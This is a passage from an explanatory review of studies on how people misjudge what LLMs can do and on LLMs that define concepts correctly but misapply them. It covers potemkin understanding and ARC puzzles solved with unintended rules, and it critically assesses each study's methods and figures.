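For most random pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those pairs as the survey went on. BERT's predictions reached an AUC of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.60 for a method that used only whether the first answer was right. People's generalisations therefore follow a pattern, partly because mistakes affect them more than successes do. For random pairs, BERT's predicted chance of a revision was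 46 percent after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one.

A more capable model can do worse if people trust it with questions it can't answer. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do all arithmetic and nothing else. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. The second model is at least as good on every question. But suppose users ask the first model only arithmetic questions, and are so impressed by the second that they ask it about all three subjects equally often. The second model is then wrong a third of the time, while the first is always right.

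To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers compared the answers of eight LLMs with BERT's estimates of what people would expect. Their score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. For a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. For a user who wants to be 99 percent sure, it had the worst, 0.379, while the much smaller Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

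The reversal rests on a small difference. At the 99 percent setting, a wrong answer weighs 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is roughly the average doubt people would have about a model's wrong answers. On that reading, people would be about 62 percent confident in the answers GPT-4 got wrong and 61 percent confident in the ones Alpaca got wrong. The score doesn't reflect that GPT-4 makes fewer mistakes, and the researchers estimated it from only 500 pairs of questions. I would not rank the models on that difference. The more worrying result is that people would have been more confident than doubtful about the wrong answers of all eight models.

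Some of these misplaced expectations look reasonable. Llama-2 70B, one of the larger models, correctly worked out which position Claire was playing after a series of swaps in a soccer match. People who saw that answer became more confident that the model could solve a nearly identical puzzle about Alice, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small comparison with judgements about people, using 585 pairs of questions on chemistry and logic. Participants were better at predicting other people's answers than an LLM's. The more confident they were about a person, the more often they were right, but this link was less clear for LLMs. This fits Mercier and colleagues' finding that people predict one another's arithmetic well.

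### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) suggest that the difference arises because people judge AI with a mental model that works for judging other people. They call this *human projection*. The mental model has two parts.

In the first part, every person or system has a single level of ability in a subject, and every problem has a level of difficulty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong student solves an easy problem with probability 0.95 and a hard one with probability 0.60, while a weak student's chances are 0.80 and 0.10. Solving the hard problem is strong evidence of high ability, because the strong student is six times as likely as the weak one to solve it, but only about 1.2 times as likely to solve the easy one. Failing the easy problem is strong evidence of low ability, because the weak student is four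 times as likely as the strong one to fail it, but only 2.25 times as likely to fail the hard one.

The second part concerns what counts as hard for an AI:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Here λ runs from 0, for someone who sees what is actually hard for the AI, to 1, for someone who assumes that whatever is hard for people is also hard for the AI.

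Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. The 2023 version of ChatGPT they used got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for people. Its mistakes were spread about evenly over the problems people found easy and hard. The researchers then asked 911 participants to predict ChatGPT's chances of solving particular problems, and another 222 to predict a random person's chances.

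Participants took human difficulty into account when forecasting ChatGPT's performance. Their average forecast fell from around 90 percent on the problems easiest for people to 65 percent on the hardest, about half as steep as the decline in forecasts about people. They thus overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. As the model predicts, seeing ChatGPT succeed on a problem also raised their expectations more if the problem was hard for people, and seeing it fail lowered them more if the problem was easy.

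People understandably expect problems that are harder for humans to be harder for an AI too. Dreyfuss and Raux acknowledge that the flat pattern comes from one old model on one set of problems, and the expectation will be useful wherever an AI struggles with the same problems we do. A second experiment is better evidence of a mistake, because its 117 participants had many chances to learn. They assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI and saw each result. Humans succeeded 78 percent of the time on the easy set and 23 percent on the hard set, while the AI succeeded 66 percent of the time on both.

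At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. Giving everything to the AI would yield about 13.2 right answers out of 20, while giving it only the hard problems and leaving the easy ones to humans would yield 14.4. When the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them, 34 percent of participants gave it everything. When the researchers presented it as a "black box", only 15 percent did. Human projection would explain this, since someone who sees the AI do better on hard problems concludes that it has more ability and must do better on easy ones too.

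Projection can also lead to underattribution, in which people deny a system an ability it has. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents some mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot for parenting questions. The mistakes were equally useless, but some were easier to understand. When asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might make the understandable mistake of explaining where to install one, or the stranger mistake of discussing baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger kind, 39 percent then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49 percent of the others. The baby-food answer would be alarming from a person, but most of Dewey's answers were very useful, so parents put off by the strange mistakes were turning down a good source of advice.

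People also project their preferences onto AI, as He, Shorrer and Xia found in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025). They had 300 Americans make nine economic choices and then predict what an AI chatbot would choose on behalf of a human user. In one problem, people gave away an average of 27 out of 100 tokens and predicted that the chatbot would give 32. GPT-4o gave 49, so the prediction was only about a fifth of the way from the human average to GPT-4o's choice. That was the largest share among the nine problems, and the smallest was 8 percent.

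People also projected their own preferences onto the chatbot. Those who gave more away expected the chatbot to give more, even in a version of the problem they had not faced. Frequent AI users predicted no better than people who rarely used it.

The study's first result depends on which AI people were predicting, but nobody had told them which one it was. In one betting problem, they predicted a stake of 36 tokens out of 100. GPT-4o staked 12 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro staked all 100. The average over the four models that He and colleagues tested was 41, so 36 was a reasonable guess about AI in general. The link between people's own choices and their predictions is harder to explain away, because a chatbot wouldn't be more generous just because the person predicting its choices was generous.

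### Belief in understanding, and reliance

The experiments on generalisation and projection measured what people expected of the AI and whether they used it, not whether they thought it understood anything. People can form expectations of an AI and use it without believing that it understands, just as they rely on calculators without thinking that calculators understand arithmetic. Reliance also depends on the stakes. Someone who thinks an answer is 80 percent likely to be right might use it in a pub quiz but not to decide whether to take a drug.

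In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 people which mental capacities an LLM had, then let them revise their decisions after seeing an LLM's advice. People who rated the LLM as more intelligent took more of its advice, but those who credited it with more capacity for experience, such as emotions, took less. The study compared people's ratings with their behaviour, so it cannot show that the ratings caused the behaviour.

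The way a model presents an answer also affects how much people trust it. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) showed people LLM answers with explanations in the models' usual fluent style and asked how likely the answers were to be right. People overestimated the answers' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to express the model's actual confidence, which its usual wording had not conveyed, people estimated accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

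*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 308 participants in which adding an explanation made people rely more on an LLM's answers, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the LLM gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. An explanation can help a reader who checks it, but its presence alone is poor evidence that the answer is right.

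People can also misjudge the work they do with an AI. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, had 246 people use AI on 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI judged their scores less accurately. A trial of medical chatbots with members of the public also found that good answers from a model do not guarantee good results for its users.

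Even experienced professionals can misjudge whether AI saves them time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in 2025 with 16 software developers working on projects they knew well. It randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. In fact, the tasks took them 19 percent longer with AI, so they could not tell whether it had saved them time even though they had done the work themselves. Coding tools have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is not evidence of how current tools affect working time.

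## Language models that define a concept correctly and then misapply it

Teachers often check whether a pupil understands an idea by asking for an explanation. GPT-4o passed this check for the ABAB rhyme scheme, correctly explaining that the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. It then had to fill in the last word of the third line in a four-line ABAB poem. The other lines ended in "out", "frost" and "lost", so the missing word had to rhyme with "out". GPT-4o chose "soft". When asked whether "out" and "soft" rhyme, it seemed to recognise that they don't.

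*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce *potemkin understanding*. The name comes from Potemkin villages, facades that give an illusion of substance. An LLM has potemkin understanding of a concept if it correctly answers the questions that would prove understanding in a person, but does not understand the concept.

### Why an exam can work for people and fail for models

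A short exam can test people's understanding of a subject because they tend to misunderstand it in familiar ways. Mancoridis and colleagues state this assumption as a formal condition.

They start with X, the set of all strings of text relevant to a concept. For the concept of a haiku, X includes possible definitions as well as poems. An *interpretation* f labels every string in X as valid (1) or invalid (0), and only one interpretation, f\*, labels them all correctly. F_h is the set of interpretations that people can have, which contains f\* and every way in which people misunderstand the concept. A *keystone set* S is a minimal set of strings with this property:

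if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

In other words, a person who gets every question in S right must have understood the concept.

A haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose people misunderstand this in only two ways. Some think the middle line has eight syllables, and others think any three-line poem counts. Both groups would accept a poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, so any person who rejects it understands the definition, and that one poem is a keystone set. An LLM might instead accept any three-line poem with 17 syllables in total. It would pass this test by rejecting the 5-8-5 poem, which has 18 syllables, but it would wrongly accept a poem with lines of 6, 5 and 6 syllables.

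An exam made of keystones is valid for LLMs when F_l = F_h, where F_l and F_h are the sets of interpretations that LLMs and people can have. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the exam would also work if LLMs had only some of our misunderstandings. The exam fails when an LLM misunderstands a concept in a way that no person does and still answers every question correctly.

As Mancoridis and colleagues note, an LLM that gets 95 percent on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95 percent on another sample drawn in the same way, even if it has potemkins. The score supports forecasts about other uses only if the LLM has no potemkins.

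### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, the researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone and then tested whether the model could use the concept. They chose 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku, 9 concepts from game theory, such as Pareto optimality, and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven LLMs each defined all 32 concepts, and the researchers judged 94.2 percent of the 224 definitions correct.

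The models then had three kinds of task:

- **Classifying** meant saying whether an example was a true instance of the concept. Each literary and game theory concept had ten examples, half of them true. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised them.
- **Generating** meant producing an instance under extra constraints. A model might have to write an example of a technique that involved friendship, used dialogue and included the word "gravity".
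- **Editing** meant changing an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a section missing.

The *potemkin rate* is the share of these tasks that a model got wrong for concepts it had defined correctly. For classifying, the paper doubles this share, because a model that guessed between "yes" and "no" would be wrong half the time:

potemkin rate for classifying = 2 × (1 − accuracy).

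Guessing therefore gives a rate of 1, and the overall rate of 0.55 means the models were wrong about 27.5 percent of the time. The paper does not double the rates for generating and editing. The table gives plain error rates for all three tasks.

| Model | Classifying: wrong | Generating: wrong | Editing: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
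| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 38% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Overall | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

The conference version of the paper by Mancoridis and colleagues gives the overall classifying rate as 0.44 instead of 0.55. This must be a mistake, because the rates for the individual models are unchanged and none is below 0.47.

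The errors were spread unevenly across subjects. In game theory, the models failed an average of 71 percent of the generating tasks, and Gemini and Qwen failed every one. For psychological biases, the average was 16 percent, and Claude made no mistakes. The game theory tasks were demanding. In one, the model had to fill a three-by-three table of payoffs so that a specified number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Sometimes all the payoffs had to be different. A person who understood Pareto optimality could still make mistakes on these tasks.

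Game theory also supplied 630 of the 791 editing results, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that one subject. Classifying is a fairer test of understanding because it adds no constraints of this kind. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers), misclassified 9 percent of the game theory examples but 41 percent of those on psychological biases.

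These results show that a correct definition is a poor guide to whether a model can use a concept. The models defined concepts correctly 94 percent of the time, so users could have identified only a few of the concepts the models later misapplied by looking for wrong definitions.

### Models that disagree with themselves

A person who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables is wrong but consistent. They will write haiku in that form and accept other people's poems in the same form. Mancoridis and colleagues wanted to know whether LLMs are consistent in this way or have conflicting ideas about the same concept.

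They asked nine models, the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, to write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate query, they showed each model an example it had written and asked whether the example was an instance of the concept. *Incoherence* is the share of cases in which the model's answer did not match the kind of example it had been asked to write, again doubled so that guessing gives 1.

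Overall incoherence was 0.22, which means the models gave contradictory answers in about 11 percent of cases. The rate was 32 percent for GPT-4o, about 31 percent for Claude, and 2 percent or less for the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. In game theory, Claude's rate was 52 percent, slightly worse than chance.

Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that potemkins reflect incoherence as well as mistaken ideas. The rhyme example fits that conclusion, but the comparison between models gives it little support. Claude was one of the least coherent models but made the fewest mistakes in generating and editing. Qwen's answers contradicted each other in only 6.5 percent of cases, but it had the highest error rate in classifying and generating. A model can be consistently wrong, so a low incoherence score does not establish that it understands a concept.

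The researchers also built an automated test that does not need people to grade the answers. It starts with questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and works like this:

1. The model answers a question about a concept. The test continues only if the answer is right.
2. The model writes five new questions that test the same concept, and answers them.
3. It also writes a version of each answer with a subtle error in it. Without these, a model that approved of everything would look perfectly consistent.
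4. In separate queries, the same model grades the answers. Each grade that differs from the expected one counts as a potemkin.

In one case, a model wrote a question about second cousins, answered it, and then rejected its own answer. Overall, 31 percent of the grades differed from the expected ones, which gives a rate of 0.62 after doubling. Before doubling, Claude had the lowest rate, 18 percent, and Gemini the highest, 43 percent.

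The paper calls this rate a lower bound on potemkins. If the model marks its own answer as incorrect, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and either error would reveal a misunderstanding. The test misses wrong answers that the model marks as correct.

This argument assumes that every unexpected grade comes from misunderstanding the concept, which seems too strong. The instructions told the model to approve an answer only if all of its reasoning was correct, so it could reject a sound answer over a side issue. It could also carelessly overlook a subtle error, or fail to put a real error into the altered answer. The true rate of misunderstanding could therefore be lower than 31 percent as well as higher. The result is stronger evidence that these models judged their own work unreliably than that they misunderstood the concepts.

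### Would people do better?

The study's most important gap is that no people did the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but they support this with examples selected to illustrate the point. We can't infer from a few striking mistakes how many ordinary ones people would make. In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the writer also regrets the lack of a human baseline. He or she guesses that people's error rate would probably not be as high as 20 to 30 percent, and accepts the results as at least some evidence that LLMs generalise badly.

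Another objection in the post is that students memorise definitions and standard problems to pass exams without understanding much. If a student can recite the definition of a Nash equilibrium but can't find one, the definition is not a keystone for people either. This objection would not undermine the general framework, which only defines what a keystone would have to do. It would be a bigger problem for the experiment, which relies on a correct definition being enough to show understanding. The researchers can't prove that any particular set of questions is a keystone set, because nobody has a list of all human misunderstandings.

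Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They agree that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we have seen them apply it a few times. So they ran a simulation in which a model passed the keystones only if it defined a concept correctly and also got several classification questions right. They then checked whether it would answer ten further questions correctly. Requiring more right answers at the start improved the results only modestly.

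Suppose that half of the correct definitions came from models that fully understood the concept and half from models that could only guess when applying it. A guesser would get all five yes-or-no questions right only once in 32 attempts, so five right answers would raise the probability of full understanding from 50 percent to about 97 percent. The small improvement suggests that the models did not divide neatly into ones that fully understood a concept and ones that had only memorised its definition.

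The simulation has weaknesses, however. Ten right answers in a row is a strict standard, which a model with 95 percent accuracy would meet only about 60 percent of the time. Most concepts also had only ten examples, too few for the simulation to use a new one for every question. It also doesn't show how people would do.

The LessWrong post criticizes the doubling of error rates for making the numbers look bigger, and a reader could easily take 0.55 to mean that the models were usually wrong. But the post also halves the rates for generating and editing, which the paper had not doubled, so it gives an overall error rate of 20 percent for those tasks instead of the correct 40 percent.

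The post also casts doubt on the examples of psychological biases, which came from 40 posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Three psychologists checked each Reddit post for two of the eleven biases, and the majority view became the right answer. That gives only about seven judgements for each bias, on questions where experts could reasonably disagree. But the main finding does not depend on these examples, because the models' error rate in classifying would still be about 25 percent without them.

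### Evidence from newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and no published study appears to have repeated the tests on newer ones. The error rates therefore shouldn't be taken as estimates for the systems people use in December 2026. Several studies from 2026 examine related problems, but none shows how common potemkins are now.

*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) compared how often two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, described a correct strategy with how often they carried one out in a type of economic game where competing sellers choose their locations. Across five experimental conditions, GPT-4.1-mini described correct strategies in 19 to 33 percent of cases but carried one out only once in 135 attempts. GPT-5-mini did better. In its best condition, it described a correct strategy in 26 percent of cases and carried one out equally often.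 Both models usually failed to describe a correct strategy, so their main problem differed from that of a model that defines nearly every concept correctly.

Models can also accept wrong definitions too readily. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gave LLMs definitions that the researchers had falsified. All the models accepted 69 of them. In another 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one other model rejected. One such definition said that a standby element takes over when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure has to be in the primary element. The study suggests that the reasoning models knew enough to fill in the missing condition and so overlooked its absence. Sometimes a model noticed the problem in its written reasoning but accepted the definition anyway, failing to apply knowledge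 it had.

One possible reason for such failures is that LLMs can learn to recall something before they learn to use it. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) taught models new facts through further training, then compared how accurately they recalled the facts with how accurately they used them in another task. When the task was to chain facts together, the models recalled the facts almost perfectly after a few passes through the training material, but their accuracy in using them stayed low for much longer and never caught up. Larger models still had the problem. The experiment concerned individual facts, so it only suggests how a model might learn to define a concept that it can't apply.

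Another study bears on whether F_l resembles F_h. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the associations that 21 models and people have with various words. In one experiment, the strongest models' associations with abstract words correlated with people's at only about 0.37, while people's correlated with one another's at about 0.92. The models' associations were also more like each other's than like people's. This makes it riskier to assume that LLMs will misunderstand abstract concepts in the ways we do, although unusual associations are not necessarily misunderstandings. Someone can think of odd things when they hear "justice" and still use the word correctly.

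### Following the rules of an invented language

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that associations between words and other surface patterns are enough to explain everything LLMs write. This claim is a strong version of the view that LLMs only repeat patterns of words and never use what the words mean, which the potemkin results could tempt someone to accept. People now often express that view by calling language models "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and her co-authors introduced in 2021.

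They described an invented language to each model without giving any examples of correct output. The language's rules went against familiar patterns, so a model that relied only on those patterns should make mistakes. They tested GPT-4o, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Qwen3, running Qwen3 both with and without written-out reasoning. Each of the five set-ups produced 50 outputs for every rule.

The simplest experiment used pairs of letters that are rare in English. One prompt listed the pairs but asked for a story in ordinary English. Another presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. If models only echoed the prompt, the pairs should have been about equally common in both stories. For GPT-4o, the pairs made up 0.2 percent of the letter pairs in a typical English story and 57 percent in a typical story in the new language. Only Llama, the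 one model without later training to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two.

In a second experiment, the models had to add an irrelevant verb after each main verb. When also instructed to make the added verb unrelated in meaning to the main verb, all the models chose less closely related verbs. This is harder to explain by surface patterns, because verbs that appear together in ordinary text are usually related.

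The hardest task was to translate English into a code of digits and punctuation marks, using about 17 rules. A 3 stands for a pronoun, 7 for a male parent, 8 for a cat and 9 for the verb "to be". A 4 marks possession on pronouns, and a 6 marks it on other words. A 5 can mean female or past tense, and a 0 separates words. An exclamation mark expresses a positive emotion. "Her mother's cat was happy" therefore becomes 354075608095!, followed by a dash. To get this right, a model has to preserve who owns what and when it happened, using symbols that do not appear in the English sentence.

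Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes produced an exact translation. Its median similarity to the right answer was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0 for OLMo and Llama. Qwen3 is unlikely to have succeeded by memorising. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 phrases from their prompts and answers and found only one, on unrelated pages such as an embroidery manual.

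These results are good evidence against the strong parrot view, at least for the better models. They are compatible with the potemkin results because the two studies tested different things. Zimmerman and colleagues tested whether LLMs can ever follow the meaning of an unfamiliar rule, which a few clear successes are enough to show. Mancoridis and colleagues tested how reliably LLMs apply concepts they can define. GPT-4o, which was in both studies, could tell when to use a list of letter pairs and when to ignore it, but could not complete the ABAB poem. Reliability is usually the more important question for someone who wants to depend on a model.

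Zimmerman and colleagues warn against reading too much into benchmarks, because models that struggled with the invented languages had done well on standard tests. OLMo 2, for example, had scored 77 percent on MMLU. They think it more plausible that some benchmarks lack construct validity than that the invented languages simply test a different ability.

The low scores on the digit code only weakly support that explanation. Text made of digits and punctuation is awkward for systems that learned mostly from ordinary words, so a model could know a good deal of chemistry and still fail at the code. The researchers also compared the translations with random strings, not with people's attempts. A better way to check whether a chemistry benchmark is valid would be to test the model on the chemistry that people want it to do. Zimmerman and colleagues also recommend testing LLMs for the setting in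 which people will use them.

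## Abstract puzzles solved with unintended rules

GPT-4o stated the rule for the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then broke it. A model can also reach the right answer by following a rule the question's designer didn't intend. Grid puzzles are useful for detecting this because a solver can give both an answer and the rule behind it.

The best-known puzzles of this kind come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule, apply it to a new grid and fill in the result cell by cell. The grids range from 1 by 1 to 30 by 30 cells and use up to ten colours. Chollet wanted the rules to require only very basic knowledge, such as what an object is, how to count and what "above" means.

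For several years, AI did badly on these puzzles. A 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a program that could solve more than 85 percent of 100 secret puzzles, but the best entry solved about 54 percent. A pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, then scored 88 percent on another set of 100. People had averaged 64 percent on a somewhat easier set.

Those scores count only the finished grids. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) used grids to measure models' performance, but also asked for the rule as some evidence of competence. They tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ConceptARC, a simpler collection of puzzles from 2023 built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids apiece, for a total of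 480 tasks.

### Four rules for one puzzle

In one ConceptARC puzzle, each demonstration starts with several coloured shapes, and the top and bottom shapes then disappear. A person and the three models explained this in four ways:

- The person wrote that one should remove the top object and the bottom object.
- Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions and keep everything in between.
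- Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two.
- o3's rule was to remove all the smallest shapes.

The person and Claude found the intended rule. Gemini's rule also fits every demonstration, but only by coincidence. The models received each grid as a table of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a colour. The puzzle's designers could have numbered the colours in any order, so a low number has no meaning in the puzzle. Gemini's answer on the test grid was wrong. The researchers classed its rule as "correct-unintended", meaning it works on the demonstrations but misses the intended idea. They classed o3's rule as incorrect because it did not fit all the demonstrations.

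Unintended rules can also produce right answers. In another puzzle, the solver sees a row of coloured cells, represented by numbers, and has to return the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest. This gave the right answer on the test grid. Suppose, though, that the row is 2, 5, 7. Each number occurs once and the second smallest is 5, which is also in the middle. If the order were 5, 2, 7, the middle colour would be 2, but Claude's rule would still return 5.

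More test grids do not always reveal an unintended rule. One puzzle asks which shape lies at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which often works because the shapes on top hide part of the one below. This rule would have succeeded on all three of the puzzle's test grids. It would fail if a hollow frame lay on top of a solid square.

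### How often the rule was not the intended one

Given the grids as digits, o3 got 77.1 percent of them right, compared with 73 percent for people. Gemini got 66.0 percent and Claude 60.2 percent. Accepting right answers in the wrong format, such as with commas between the rows, would have raised Claude's score to 72.5 percent.

To compare the three models' rules, the team used a version of the test in which the models could also write and run Python code. There o3 got 75.6 percent of the grids right. Converting the paper's percentages into numbers of tasks gives this breakdown for o3:

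| Rule that o3 stated | Right grid | Wrong grid |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 264 | 11 |
| Fits the demonstrations but unintended | 76 | 61 |
| Does not fit the demonstrations | 23 | 42 |
| Unclear or missing | 0 | 3 |

About 27 percent of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was about the same for Gemini, 19 percent for Claude and 7 percent for people. o3 scored 77.1 percent when it worked without Python, and in that setting its share was nearly 32 percent.

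The table also shows why the rule matters for forecasting. o3's grid was right 96 percent of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only 55 percent of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. This difference is partly true by definition, because the right grid is whatever the intended rule produces. But it also shows that a rule can fit every demonstration and still often fail on the next grid.

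Looking at rules also changes how the models compare. In this version of the test, o3 got 99 more grids right than Claude, yet each stated the intended rule in about 57 percent of tasks. About half of o3's lead came from applying the intended rule more accurately, and the other half from unintended or incorrect rules that happened to give the right grid.

### How far the comparison with people holds

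The 7 percent figure for people is the least certain number in the study. It comes from an earlier experiment that collected rules only for correct grids, and about 19 percent of those rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these unclassified rules were unintended or incorrect, the figure for people would be 26 percent, almost the same as o3's. That is unlikely, since people who describe a rule badly may still have found the intended one, but the true gap could be smaller than the reported one.

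People also saw coloured pictures, while the models read digits. Someone working from a table of digits might well notice that the largest number always moves. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this, but reply that other researchers had used scores from the same digit tables to argue that models reason with humanlike abstractions. Their reply answers the objection for those claims, because a correct grid is weak evidence of the intended rule if 27 percent of correct grids come without it. The reply does not show that people would do better with digits.

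Classifying the rules took judgement, and when four team members independently classified the same 192 rules, each pair agreed on 85 percent of them on average (a kappa of 0.70). The models' rules also varied between attempts. In three runs on 48 tasks, each model's rule received the same label every time on only 54 to 56 percent of the tasks. The results therefore describe how often a model states unintended rules, not a fixed way it solves a particular puzzle.

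A model might also describe a rule that it did not use. To check for this, the team compared each rule with the grid the model produced and found that they matched more than 90 percent of the time, including when the grid was wrong. A match is the strongest evidence that the model used the rule it described when the grid is wrong, because few rules would lead to the same mistake. It is weaker evidence when the model describes an unintended rule but produces a correct grid, because the intended rule would have produced that grid too.

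People misread these puzzles as well. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave 75 ARC puzzles to 260 people, who had three attempts at each. They solved about 90 percent of the puzzles in a supervised experiment and 80 percent in a larger one online. On some puzzles, many people made exactly the same mistake. In one puzzle about completing a rotated pattern, 54 people got the right grid on their first attempt, but three particular wrong grids together were more common.

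Mancoridis and colleagues argued that a short exam works for people because people share mistakes like these. The word counts in Beger and colleagues' study suggest that models misread puzzles differently from people. People's rules, even when unintended, tended to mention objects and shapes, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and numbers.

### Pictures and symbols instead of digits

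The models did much worse when they were given pictures of the grids. Even with Python, o3 got only 29.2 percent of the grids right, Claude 6.9 percent and Gemini 5.8 percent. Yet o3 stated the intended rule in 40.0 percent of tasks, Claude in 14.4 percent and Gemini in 23.5 percent. In nearly half the tasks where o3 found the intended rule, it produced the wrong grid.

Much of the models' trouble with pictures came from misreading them. They often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place, and the team found visual errors of this kind in 49 percent of o3's answers and 77 percent of Gemini's. Someone who looked only at the scores would have underestimated how well these models could find an abstract rule when the puzzles were shown as pictures and, at least for o3 and Gemini, overestimated it when they were given as digits.

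Some unintended rules relied on the numbers that stood for colours, so the researchers also tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on ARC puzzles with every digit replaced by a symbol, such as "?" for 1 and "&" for 2. On the original ARC benchmark, its score fell from 77 to 63 percent in one run and from 81 to 67 percent in another. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor, it fell from about 23 percent to between 13 and 17 percent. The symbols did not change the intended rules, so a solver that relied only on those rules should have scored the same.

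The researchers describe this experiment as preliminary and suggest that training had fitted the model too closely to digits. Tables of punctuation marks may also be harder for a language model to read, much as a shuffled alphabet made the letter puzzles harder for an unrelated reason, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that the model was relying on numerical order. Either way, the score with digits poorly predicted the score with symbols. GPT-5.2 still solved most of the original puzzles after the change, so number tricks cannot explain most of its success on them.

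### Five uses of the same rule

In 2026 some of the same researchers adapted the potemkin tests to ARC. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, gave five models 400 public ARC puzzles and asked them to do five things with each rule besides solving the puzzle:

- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five new pairs of grids follows it
- make up a new pair that follows it
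- repair a pair that breaks it
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved between 84 and 89 percent of the puzzles in the usual way. Across all five models, the share of puzzles on which a model passed all five extra tests was 25 to 52 percentage points lower than its ordinary score. Some of that drop is expected, because a model with a 90 percent chance of passing each of five independent tests would pass all of them only 59 percent of the time. The ranking also changed, which is harder to explain this way. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest ordinary score, 63 percent, but passed all five tests on 39 percent of the puzzles, while MiniMax M2.5 solved 73 percent in the usual way and passed all five tests on only 21 percent.

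The researchers also wrote 50 new puzzles, which the models could not have seen in training. No model passed all five tests on more than 8 percent of them. The models had particular trouble rejecting wrong grids made by people, and accepted between 47 and 71 percent of them. They were usually much better at spotting errors that a computer had introduced, so a test that used only those errors would have made them look more discerning.

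As in the original potemkin study, no ordinary people took the five tests. Two or three team members tried to produce the right grid for each new puzzle, and the team kept the puzzle if at least one of them succeeded. To save money, the team ran most of the models with little reasoning effort. The results are good evidence that solving a puzzle does not guarantee that a model can use its rule in other ways, but they probably underestimate what these models could do with more time to reason.

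The researchers took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests and retested it ten times on each with fresh grids. It failed at least once on 15 of them.

### Ten test grids for each rule

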